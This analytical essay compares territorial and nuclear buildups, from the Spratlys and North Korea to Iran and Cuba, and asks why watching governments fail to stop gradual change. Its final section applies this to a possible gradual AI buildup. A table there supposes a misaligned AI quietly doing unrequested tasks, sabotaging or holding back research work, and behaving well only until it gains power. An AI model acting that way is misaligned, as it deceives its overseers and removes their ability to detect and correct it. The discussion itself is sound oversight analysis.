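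Maass's definition covers builders who plan the whole series and those who just hope for more and exploit each opening. Even a single failed attempt can count. This is a reasonable way to describe how governments behave, but it makes the label easy to apply and hard to disprove. Maass says he chose his two main cases, Florida and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the model closely. They illustrate how it works, but we can't use them to estimate how often a first slice leads to a second.

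A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly complains that defence planners use "fait accompli" for several strategies that don't fit the term, including plans to conquer an American ally before help arrives. It says that true faits accomplis are mostly seizures of small islands or remote, thinly populated land in long-running disputes. The Spratlys fit that description well, but North Korea's arsenal fits it less well because North Korea took no territory and twice shut down its reactor.

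Answering the objection requires evidence from before the series was complete. Such evidence exists for the Spratlys, where the shipbuilder's pictures and the reports of a plan for Fiery Cross both came before the dredging there. North Korea's record is more mixed. In 1994 an observer could have pointed to its two larger reactors as the obvious next steps towards a much bigger arsenal, but North Korea never finished them, so nobody now lists them among the steps that the world let pass.

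Hindsight makes watchers look worse than they were, because people remember the series of steps that were completed and forget the ones that stopped. If most small encroachments stop early, a government that gave this one a 30 per cent chance of continuing may have judged well and been unlucky. This does not excuse decisions that watchers made after they knew the plan, such as accepting the failure of the freeze in August 2014.

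## Do people and governments react less when change comes gradually?

The watcher in Fearon's model sees the true size of each step and still gives way. A more familiar explanation for inaction is that people stop noticing the change. The usual illustration is a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pot that warms slowly. The story is apocryphal, but it combines two testable claims, that people perceive gradual change less clearly and that they tolerate more of it as a result. The main studies concern cheating and the climate, so they apply to island building and nuclear weapons programs only by analogy.

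### Pennies in a jar

To mimic the position of an auditor paid by the client, Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people, mostly students, to check guesses of how much money was in a pictured jar of pennies, which always held about $10. To approve a guess, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. They earned 4 per cent of every guess they approved, so high guesses paid better. But a computer checked one decision in ten and deducted $5 if the participant had approved a guess outside that range.

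Half the participants saw accurate guesses for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other half saw guesses that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then judged the same six inflated guesses. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect of the jump faded quickly, with the abrupt group's approval rising from 3 per cent for the first $14 guess to 37 per cent for the sixth.

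A second experiment, with 74 people, helps to show whether people missed the change or noticed it and tolerated it. After 12 rounds, participants estimated the money in the jar themselves, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23. The gradual group's perception had shifted, but not nearly as far as the $14 that many of them had just approved. These figures suggest that much of the effect came from people approving guesses they probably did not believe.

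There is now strong reason to doubt the whole result. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors disclose who handled the data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original finding. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. Harvard Business School had earlier concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to The Atlantic. She denies wrongdoing. The 2009 paper also reports a sample of 200 for one test, although 74 people judging two rounds make only 148 decisions.

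A failed replication is evidence, though not proof, that gradual change has no effect. Single findings in this field are uncertain even before anyone retests them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes new tests of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 55 per cent of the claims held up. Suppose an effect has an even chance of being real, and a replication would detect a real effect nine times in ten. If the replication fails, the chance that the effect is real falls to about one in ten.

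*The Slippery Slope* (2015), a related paper, examines how people's own small transgressions grow into larger ones. That question concerns the country building the islands rather than the governments watching it, so the paper does not fill the gap.

### Weather that people stop mentioning

There is better evidence that people's sense of what is normal changes with experience. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted weather tweets in each county and week, and compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could test whether people comment less on an unusual temperature once they have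 had it for several years in a row.

They do. People commented more on the weather when a cold week was three degrees Celsius below the old average, but the effect disappeared in places that had been that cold for more than five years in a row. Comments on humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

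To test whether people had adapted, the team measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, and the effect was still there after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy. The team then applied this short memory to projections for a future with high emissions. About a quarter of the years this century would feel cooler than expected, even as the country grew much hotter.

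The study measures what people tweet about, and people can still vote on an issue after they stop tweeting about it. Moore and colleagues say the link between this conversation and support for climate policy is "not straightforward". They also think people may not get used to storms, floods and fires in the same way.

The time scale also matters for the two buildups. China did most of its dredging in the Spratlys in about two years, so if people judge arms buildups as they judge weather, those watching would still have been comparing the new islands with bare reefs. North Korea's nuclear programme has lasted for decades, long enough for people's baseline to shift. An American official who started work in 2015 had never dealt with a North Korea that had not tested a bomb. Analysts have some protection against this because they can always compare new satellite pictures with old ones, but a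 minister reading their summary may compare it only with last year's.

### A lake that froze or did not

Presentation can affect how serious a slow change looks. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired each temperature graph with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend.

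People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, and people who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The effect is modest, since if one picked a person from each group at random, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about 61 per cent of the time.

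The same team found the effect again in a second study with 440 people, in a version with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. These repeats make the result much firmer than those of the penny experiments, although a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern broke. None of the graphs contained one, but 73 per cent of people shown the lake record said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. People who thought they saw a break also rated the impact higher.

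The explanation is partly statistical. Winter temperatures vary from year to year, so a reader can mistake a slow rise for normal variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, and as frozen years become rarer, the record seems to change suddenly. An ideal statistical model produced the same illusion from the same kind of data. When the researchers set the model's year-to-year variation below its true level, it detected sharper breaks in the temperatures too. So a watcher who overestimates how much a rival's activity normally varies will be slower to recognise a trend.

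Liu and colleagues conclude that people communicating a gradual danger should "define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions". But they measured how serious a change seemed to people who saw 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas people watching a real change receive the data a little at a time. They also did not measure whether anyone would do more about it.

In North Korea's case, a nuclear test is like the lake in the experiment, and a growing stock of uranium is like the temperature. The UN imposed sanctions within days of the 2006 test, whereas the Clinton administration did not act on early signs that the North was buying centrifuges. The contrast fits the experiment. But a test also removes real doubt about whether the device works, so some of the stronger reaction was justified, though it did little to stop the programme.

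### Between the warning and the decision

Governments employ some people to notice threats and others to decide what to do, so they can fail to act even when everyone perceives the threat correctly. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines this problem in slowly developing crises. Specialists in the field agree that prevention has no chance without early warning, but it is harder to explain why early warning so often isn't enough. *Warning without response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, says that even robust warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

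The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, describes warning as communicating a threat in order to prompt and enable an informed response. By that standard, a report fails if an official reads and believes it but does not respond.

The official who receives a warning often has no authority to act on it. Admiral Harris could warn publicly about China's islands, but only the president could approve a patrol near them. The same problem can arise between governments, as in the Spratlys, where Manila made the correct forecast but Washington had the navy that could act on it.

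*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, de Franco and colleagues, 2010) treats preventive policy as a matter of persuasion, so it matters who gives the warning, whom they need to convince and what that person stands to lose by agreeing. A president who accepts that a rival is building a bomb has to choose between a dangerous response and an embarrassing failure to respond, but asking for more evidence postpones that choice.

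Officials who face many slowly developing crises cannot act on all of them, and an uncertain warning does not justify a costly or risky response. According to the online encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations, a weaker source than the studies above, "Overload induces passivity." When North Korea started moving its reactor fuel again in 2003, the officials in Washington who had to deal with it were also planning the invasion of Iraq.

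Warnings also tend to come without a recommended action. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, governments seldom connect their warning systems to preventive measures. If an official reads that dredging is likely at Fiery Cross but receives no proposed response, they have to commission options, consult lawyers and allies, and find money before they have anything to decide, so it is easier to ask for another report.

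Some invented numbers show why this can matter more than detection. Suppose a warning has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right office and an 80 per cent chance of convincing the people there. It then has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of three further steps: getting onto a crowded agenda, coming with a usable option and winning the decision. Multiplying these chances together gives a 9 per cent chance that the warning leads to action.

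| Change | Chance that the warning leads to action |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The warning always reaches the right office | 10% |
| Officials always believe it | 11% |
| A usable option is ready 90% of the time | 16% |
| All three | 23% |

In reality these stages affect each other, because an official with no good options has a reason to doubt the warning. But the table shows how a government could keep improving its satellites and still act much as it did before.

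North Korea's record gives some support for preparing options in advance, especially modest ones. The uncertain warning about a secret plant at Kumchang-ri justified asking for a visit but would not have justified an air strike. Prepared options may still go unused, however, as the Pentagon's plan for Yongbyon did in 1994.

A report on genocide prevention from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that many people who study such crises go further and think early warning is not the problem at all, because it is so hard to win political support for early action and to make bureaucracies respond quickly. The report still argues for better warning, partly because governments can use the same information to judge whether their sanctions or mediation are working. That is a fair defence, since the inspectors' presence in North Korea was useful long after the first alarm.

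Whether a government seems to have missed a warning also depends on when someone judges it. *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (Jentleson, ed., 1999), a study of why preventive diplomacy succeeds or fails, includes North Korea as one of its ten cases. Inspectors were still monitoring the freeze at Yongbyon at the time, so an author could reasonably have described a warning that led to effective action. Four years later, North Korea was reprocessing the fuel covered by the freeze.

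### Does publicity help?

If officials are slow to act on a private warning, publishing it might shame the builder or make inaction embarrassing for leaders in the country that spotted the buildup. The Philippines tried this in May 2014, when it published photographs of Johnson South Reef. Nearly all of the dredging was still to come, so the exposure was early enough to matter, but China carried on.

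The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations can weaken a rule. Governments often follow a rule because they believe others do. A public violation makes them doubt this, and if no punishment follows, they also learn that breaking the rule is fairly safe. A government that wants to preserve the rule may therefore do better to stay quiet and pressure the violator in private.

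Vietnam greatly expanded its own islands after watching China build in public without serious punishment. This is weak evidence that China's unpunished building weakened a rule, because there was not much of a rule to weaken. Vietnam had refused to limit its building before China's largest islands existed, and the 2002 declaration did not clearly forbid such work. Vietnam may also have been reacting to the Chinese bases themselves, which it would have done even without published photographs.

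The nuclear case fits the argument less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a much clearer rule, and North Korea's violations have been public for decades. Yet Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with the most reason to follow North Korea, have not built nuclear weapons. American protection probably explains much of this. Exposing a violation is less likely to lead other countries to break the rule when they have another reason to feel safe.

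Shaming also has little effect on a builder that wants its work to be seen. A secret arsenal cannot deter anyone, so once North Korea had some weapons, it partly benefited from foreign attention to its enrichment plants.

Published satellite images of the Spratlys drew fuller explanations from China and let anyone check its claim that the dredging had stopped. The public attention they attracted may also have helped win support for the US aid programme for South-East Asian navies and coast guards. The United States announced the programme in the same month that it flew a CNN crew past the islands, which suggests a link but does not prove one.

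### How much did dulled perception matter in the two cases?

The officials closest to both buildups noticed them early and said so. A failure to notice gradual change therefore cannot explain why these officials did not stop the buildups.

The idea that people react less to gradual change better explains the first half-year in the Spratlys. While China seemed to be catching up with its neighbours, an observer could easily mistake the start of a trend for ordinary variation, as Liu and colleagues' model does with temperatures. That mistake delayed wider criticism, and perhaps firmer proposals, until the summer of 2014. After that, the jump in scale at Fiery Cross was large enough for anyone to see. Newspapers and governments reacted more loudly, but China finished the runway.

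North Korea's nuclear tests were sudden, but they didn't lead to a response that stopped its buildup either, which suggests that gradualness wasn't the main obstacle. The 2006 test led to sanctions and then a deal that shut down North Korea's reactor for several years, which is more than its slow purchase of centrifuges ever produced. Later tests led to more sanctions but no comparable shutdown. Governments may have been less shocked by then, but North Korea also had more weapons and using force against it had become more dangerous, which could also explain the weaker results.

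Shifting expectations fit the recent record best. China's new island at Antelope Reef has drawn milder objections than the Spratly works did ten years earlier. Moore and colleagues found that people judge the weather against a period of less than ten years, and a Chinese air base on a reef was no longer strange. Lower stakes and other crises could also explain the muted response, and internal records could help distinguish these explanations. Officials who had grown used to such islands would have rated Antelope as routine without much analysis, while officials who were deterred or distracted would have called it serious and still recommended doing little.

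## When have visible buildups been stopped?

China's islands and North Korea's arsenal were chosen for this comparison because the builders succeeded, which statisticians call selecting on the outcome. The two cases can show how governments fail to stop a buildup they are watching, but not how often that happens. If governments had noticed 100 dangerous buildups since 1945 and stopped 90 of them, someone who studied two of the other ten would see only failures, just as they would if governments had never stopped any.

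The bias is hard to remove because buildups that stop early, like North Korea's two larger reactors, attract little study. A government that wanted a weapon but never started because it expected an attack doesn't appear on any list.

Adding famous successes does not fix this selection bias, since people remember those for their outcomes too. But the successes show that a buildup can be stopped, and comparing them with the two failures helps to judge the explanations for inaction.

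### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. American agencies watched the ships arrive, but Washington did not stop smaller steps, including the delivery of anti-aircraft missiles. In an official estimate on 19 September, American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to send missiles that could hit American cities. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the launch sites, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later.

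In September, Kennedy had already said publicly that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning came too late to deter Moscow, whose ships were already on the way, but it made doing nothing harder. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said he did not care. He thought that backing down would increase the danger because he had said the opposite.

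On 24 October the US Navy began a blockade of Cuba. It kept further missiles out but could not remove those already there, so Kennedy also prepared an air strike and an invasion. Four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy accepted a real risk of nuclear war to stop the Soviet buildup in Cuba, so fear of escalation does not always keep a government from acting. He was also lucky. Several of his advisers favoured an invasion, and American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against one.

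### Two reactors, 1981 and 2007

Iraq was building a reactor near Baghdad, known as Osirak, that France had supplied for peaceful research. Iraq had agreed inspection arrangements with the IAEA, but Israel feared that the reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb. According to an account on iranians.global, Israel's early attempts to stop the project included failed diplomacy with France and the United States. In spring 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core in a French port, damaging but not destroying it.

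Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that in 1977 Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly strike Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iranian jets hit the reactor in September 1980, after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Whether the attack kept Iraq from building a bomb is still disputed. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. But in *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

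Both sides can be partly right, because the strike seems to have made Iraq want a bomb more but also made one harder to build. Without the Gulf War, people might now remember the raid as the reason Iraq became a nuclear power.

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was much less visible. From above it looked like a plain square building in the desert, and Israel reportedly identified it from photographs taken inside. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have done it, "no sweat", but he thought attacking without warning or a public justification would cause a severe backlash.

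Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it had started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to let the matter drop. According to Fuhrmann, few leaders condemned the attack. No replacement reactor is known, so this is a better example of a lasting stop than Osirak.

### Iran, from limits to war

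In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. One limit was a cap of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment, far below the roughly 90 per cent that a bomb needs.

Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, arguing that its limits were temporary and that it ignored Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. As with North Korea's freeze, the United States ended an agreement that had held back a visible programme, this time without evidence that the other country was breaking the main limits.

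By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran denies that it wants a bomb. On 12 June it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. The bombing started before they could visit, and they have never seen the plant, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026).

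Israel began the attack on 13 June, and American bombers joined nine days later. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". According to Israel National News, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, later said that the three main sites were "massively damaged" but the enriched uranium was largely unaffected.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and once again striking nuclear sites. Iran responded with missiles and drones and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that the two sides signed a memorandum in June to prepare a peace deal, but it later collapsed.

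The war has not ended. CBS News' *Live Updates* of 4 December describes an American naval blockade that has turned back at least 163 ships, though Iran still gets some oil past it. Trump no longer thinks he needs a deal and said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense". Grossi told reporters in April that the 2015 agreement could not be the basis for a new one, according to UN Geneva's *2015 nuclear deal 'no basis' for any new agreement with Iran* (2026).

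It is too early to say this buildup has been stopped. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no repair work at the damaged plants since June 2025. That suggests the strikes halted the visible part of the programme. But the uranium remains unaccounted for, and a hidden plant could enrich it further.

### Did a warning save Scarborough Shoal?

China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 but built nothing there. An outpost at the shoal would be only 230 kilometres from the main Philippine island, according to Space Daily's *Obama warns China over South China Sea ruling*. In early 2016 China sent survey ships to the shoal, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, said publicly that China might reclaim land there next.

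Obama met Xi in Washington on 31 March. Mother Jones (2016) quotes a Financial Times report that he warned Xi of serious consequences if China built at the shoal, and that Chinese ships then left the area. In April the US Air Force flew four attack aircraft near the shoal, and a carrier group returned to the South China Sea.

To connect these events, Cooper and Douglas (2016) hypothesize in *Successful Signaling at Scarborough Shoal* that Washington learned of a possible Chinese plan and decided to deter it before work began, which it had not done in the Spratlys. Washington seems to have delivered the threat privately and cancelled a naval patrol elsewhere so that Beijing could back down without embarrassment. Cooper and Douglas also think the choice of aircraft mattered because the A-10 is built to survive hits, so using it suggested that Washington would accept some risk.

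The timing supports them, but other evidence is weaker. The former official who described the warning to the Financial Times said the Chinese military wanted to act, but there was not necessarily any sign that Xi had decided to. Soon after the meeting, the Lowy Institute could only guess that Obama might have raised dredging, because nobody had reported his remarks. NDTV describes Chinese vessels at the shoal again that September, so their withdrawal in the spring did not last.

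China had other reasons to wait. An international tribunal was about to rule on its claims, and new construction would have looked like open defiance. In June 2016 Rodrigo Duterte, who wanted better relations with Beijing, became president of the Philippines. His foreign minister said that Xi promised Duterte that October not to build at Scarborough, according to IBTimes UK's *Xi Jinping promised Duterte China will not build on Scarborough Shoal*. That promise cannot explain China's restraint in the previous six months, but it may explain some of it afterwards.

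How much credit the warning deserves depends on how likely China was to build without it. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is an even chance that such a warning always works or never works. If China had a 90 per cent chance of building without the warning, the absence of an island should raise the analyst's confidence that the warning works to 91 per cent. If the chance was 20 per cent, confidence should rise to 56 per cent.

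The survey ships and the military's lobbying suggest that the danger was real, so the warning probably helped in 2016, but it is a poor explanation for the years since. Obama left office in January 2017, and the dredging at Antelope Reef in 2025 was China's first major island building in the South China Sea in eight years. In May 2017, CSIS still treated reclamation at Scarborough as a real possibility and advised Washington to base the firmness of its response on whether the Philippines would share the risk.

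### What separates the cases?

| Case | What the watchers saw | Line named in advance | Means at hand | Expected retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Shipments all summer, missiles in October | Yes, in public | Blockade, air strike, invasion | Possible nuclear war | Moscow removed the missiles in a trade |
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor at a known site | None in public | Air strike on one building | Limited | Israel destroyed it; a secret programme followed |
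| Syria, 2007 | A disguised reactor | Only a general Israeli policy | Air strike on one building | Uncertain, but Syria was weaker | Israel destroyed it; no known replacement |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Declared sites, with inspectors | Yes, limits in a written deal | Sanctions and relief from them | Low while the deal held | Limits held until the US withdrew |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Declared sites until June 2025, much less since | Yes, repeatedly | Air strikes, blockade | Missiles, attacks on shipping | Badly damaged plants, missing uranium, continuing war |
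| Scarborough Shoal, 2016 | Survey ships | Yes, reportedly in private | Aircraft and warships nearby | A clash with China | No island |
| Spratlys, 2013–16 | Dredging from the first months | None with a penalty | Patrols and sanctions; only force could halt it | A clash with China | Seven islands, three runways |
| North Korea, 1979–2026 | Plutonium plants well, centrifuges poorly | Several, with no consistent response | Strike plan, sanctions, aid | Attack on Seoul, later nuclear war | Eight-year freeze, then an arsenal |

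How visible a buildup is does not predict whether it will be stopped. The public had far better pictures of the Spratly works, which went ahead, than of al-Kibar, which Israel destroyed. A watcher needs enough information to find the target and decide that it is dangerous, but further detail does not seem to have changed much.

Publicly declared red lines also do not explain well which buildups were stopped. Israel bombed Osirak without having declared one. Trump drew one in a 2017 tweet, but North Korea kept testing missiles. Kennedy's red line did not deter Moscow from putting missiles in Cuba, but it made it harder for him to accept them, so a red line can influence the government that draws it even when it does not deter the other side.

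The means available to opposing governments are a better predictor of whether a buildup was stopped. Israel had to destroy only one building at Osirak and one at al-Kibar. In Cuba, the blockade stopped more missiles from arriving. The 2015 Iran deal limited enrichment itself. In the Spratlys, the measures governments tried only made building less attractive to China. But suitable means are not enough. In 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and the United States did not use it.

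Expected retaliation explains the different decisions about Iraq and North Korea, since North Korea could do far more damage to Seoul than Iraq could do to an Israeli city. It does not explain Cuba, where Kennedy acted despite facing the worst possible retaliation on this list. He thought he had a lot to lose by accepting the missiles, much more than anyone in Washington would lose from a runway in the Spratlys.

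So the watcher seems to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting, as in Maass's formula. But it is hard to measure what the watcher stood to lose without looking at what it did, because any government will say that vital interests were at stake if it risked war and deny it if it stayed out.

The Cuban settlement, the Iran deal and North Korea's eight-year freeze all gave the builder something it wanted, though threats may also have helped to produce each agreement. China received no comparable offer in the Spratlys, where the proposed freeze would have required more of it than of its rivals.

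These patterns come from eight hand-picked cases, and in most of them the main watcher was the United States or Israel. With so few cases, other differences between them could explain the results just as well.

### What larger studies found

Studies of attacks on nuclear programmes partly address the selection problem. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack when they felt threatened by the other side's programme, especially if the two had fought before or the builder was highly autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them.

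Other researchers later reran the analysis in Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) with the original data and code. They got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Rerunning the analysis can catch calculation errors, but it cannot test the historical judgements behind the data.

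The finding about retaliation seems to conflict with the decision not to attack North Korea in 1994. Fuhrmann himself writes that the expected military consequences helped deter the United States from attacking North Korea then and China in the early 1960s. He adds that India gave up a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the data include governments that considered an attack as well as those that carried one out. Leaders may ask for a strike plan despite fearing retaliation, then decide not to use it because of that fear.

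Fuhrmann's survey also allows a rough comparison. Rivals seriously considered striking facilities in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea during their nuclear programmes but did not go ahead, and all six obtained nuclear weapons. Attackers damaged facilities serving the programmes of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and none of the four is known to have built a bomb.

This contrast exaggerates what force can do. Attackers tend to choose programmes that are at an early stage, concentrated in a few places and weakly defended, and these might have failed anyway. Germany and Iraq also lost wars, and Iran still has the knowledge and perhaps the material to continue. The comparison is better evidence about inaction, since countries often went on to build a bomb after others decided not to strike.

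Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks caused even less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi plants escaped damage because the United States did not know about them.

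The strikes that worked came well before a threat was imminent, when they had the least support in international law. Bush, for example, was confident that a strike in Syria would succeed but not that he could justify it. Waiting for better evidence may make it easier to win support, but it may also give the builder time to spread its work across several sites.

### Stopping a programme and losing sight of it

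Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have hidden others, and had the expertise to rebuild quickly.

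The attack came 13 years later, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so it does not refute their theory. Their doubts about the effects of an attack look partly right. Iran does not appear to have rebuilt quickly, but most of its uranium survived and nobody outside the country can rule out a hidden plant.

Braut-Hegghammer had also warned about Iran in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. She thinks an attack can discourage a state that has barely started, because rebuilding looks too expensive. A state that can already make its own bomb fuel recovers faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Outsiders may also relax after a strike while the work moves underground. There is no public proof that Iran has decided to build a bomb since the strikes, but conclusive evidence is now much harder to get.

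Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Since the strikes, its inspectors have visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors have lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent and another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. The agency's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

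Two days after the report, Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. The US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

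## What would a gradual AI buildup look like, and how much of it could be seen?

Inspectors can lose track of Iran's enriched uranium because it takes up little space, but the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can find them and estimate their size. Outsiders learn much less about the AI systems running inside, and even the developer cannot reliably tell what goals those systems have.

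Companies and governments are already building most of what a misaligned AI would need, for reasons of their own. A watcher would see plenty of construction, but a data centre that will one day serve a misaligned system looks like any other. Some parts of a buildup would reveal much more than others:

| Part | What outsiders can see | What only the developer can see | What nobody can read reliably |
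|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Buildings, cooling equipment, permits | Which models run there, and on what tasks | Whether a model is also doing something nobody asked for |
| Chips | Sales, and the supply of scarce parts | Its exact stock and where it is | How many smuggled chips are in use |
| Robots and factories | Plants, land, products | The software that controls them | What that software would do with them in a conflict |
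| AI research | Released products, company statements | Unreleased models, and the share of work AI does | Whether the AI is holding back or sabotaging some of the work |
| Authority and access | Contracts, laws, announcements | Permissions, and how often staff overrule the AI | Whether people still decide or only approve |
| Aims | Public behaviour | Test results and internal reasoning | Whether good behaviour would last once the AI had more power |

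### Data centres and chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI sites. Its announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, describes the sites' true capacity as opaque until then, although the buildings were visible.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts often get a rough location from a news report or company statement, then search satellite images for a large building with cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. By counting and measuring the cooling fans, they can estimate how much heat the equipment removes, and so how much power the computers use. At one Google building in Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI judged that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because its moving fans left coloured traces in an image.

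The method sometimes gives wrong estimates. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's capacity could therefore be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the three sites is uncertain.

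The spending is also visible. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed what their operations brought in by the third quarter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says a site like Abilene takes a few thousand workers about two years to build, roughly as long as China's main dredging campaign in the Spratlys took.

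Someone who watched only electricity use would underestimate the growth. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Over 20 months, power grows fourfold and computing about sevenfold. Better algorithms add to AI progress without any change to the buildings. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms.

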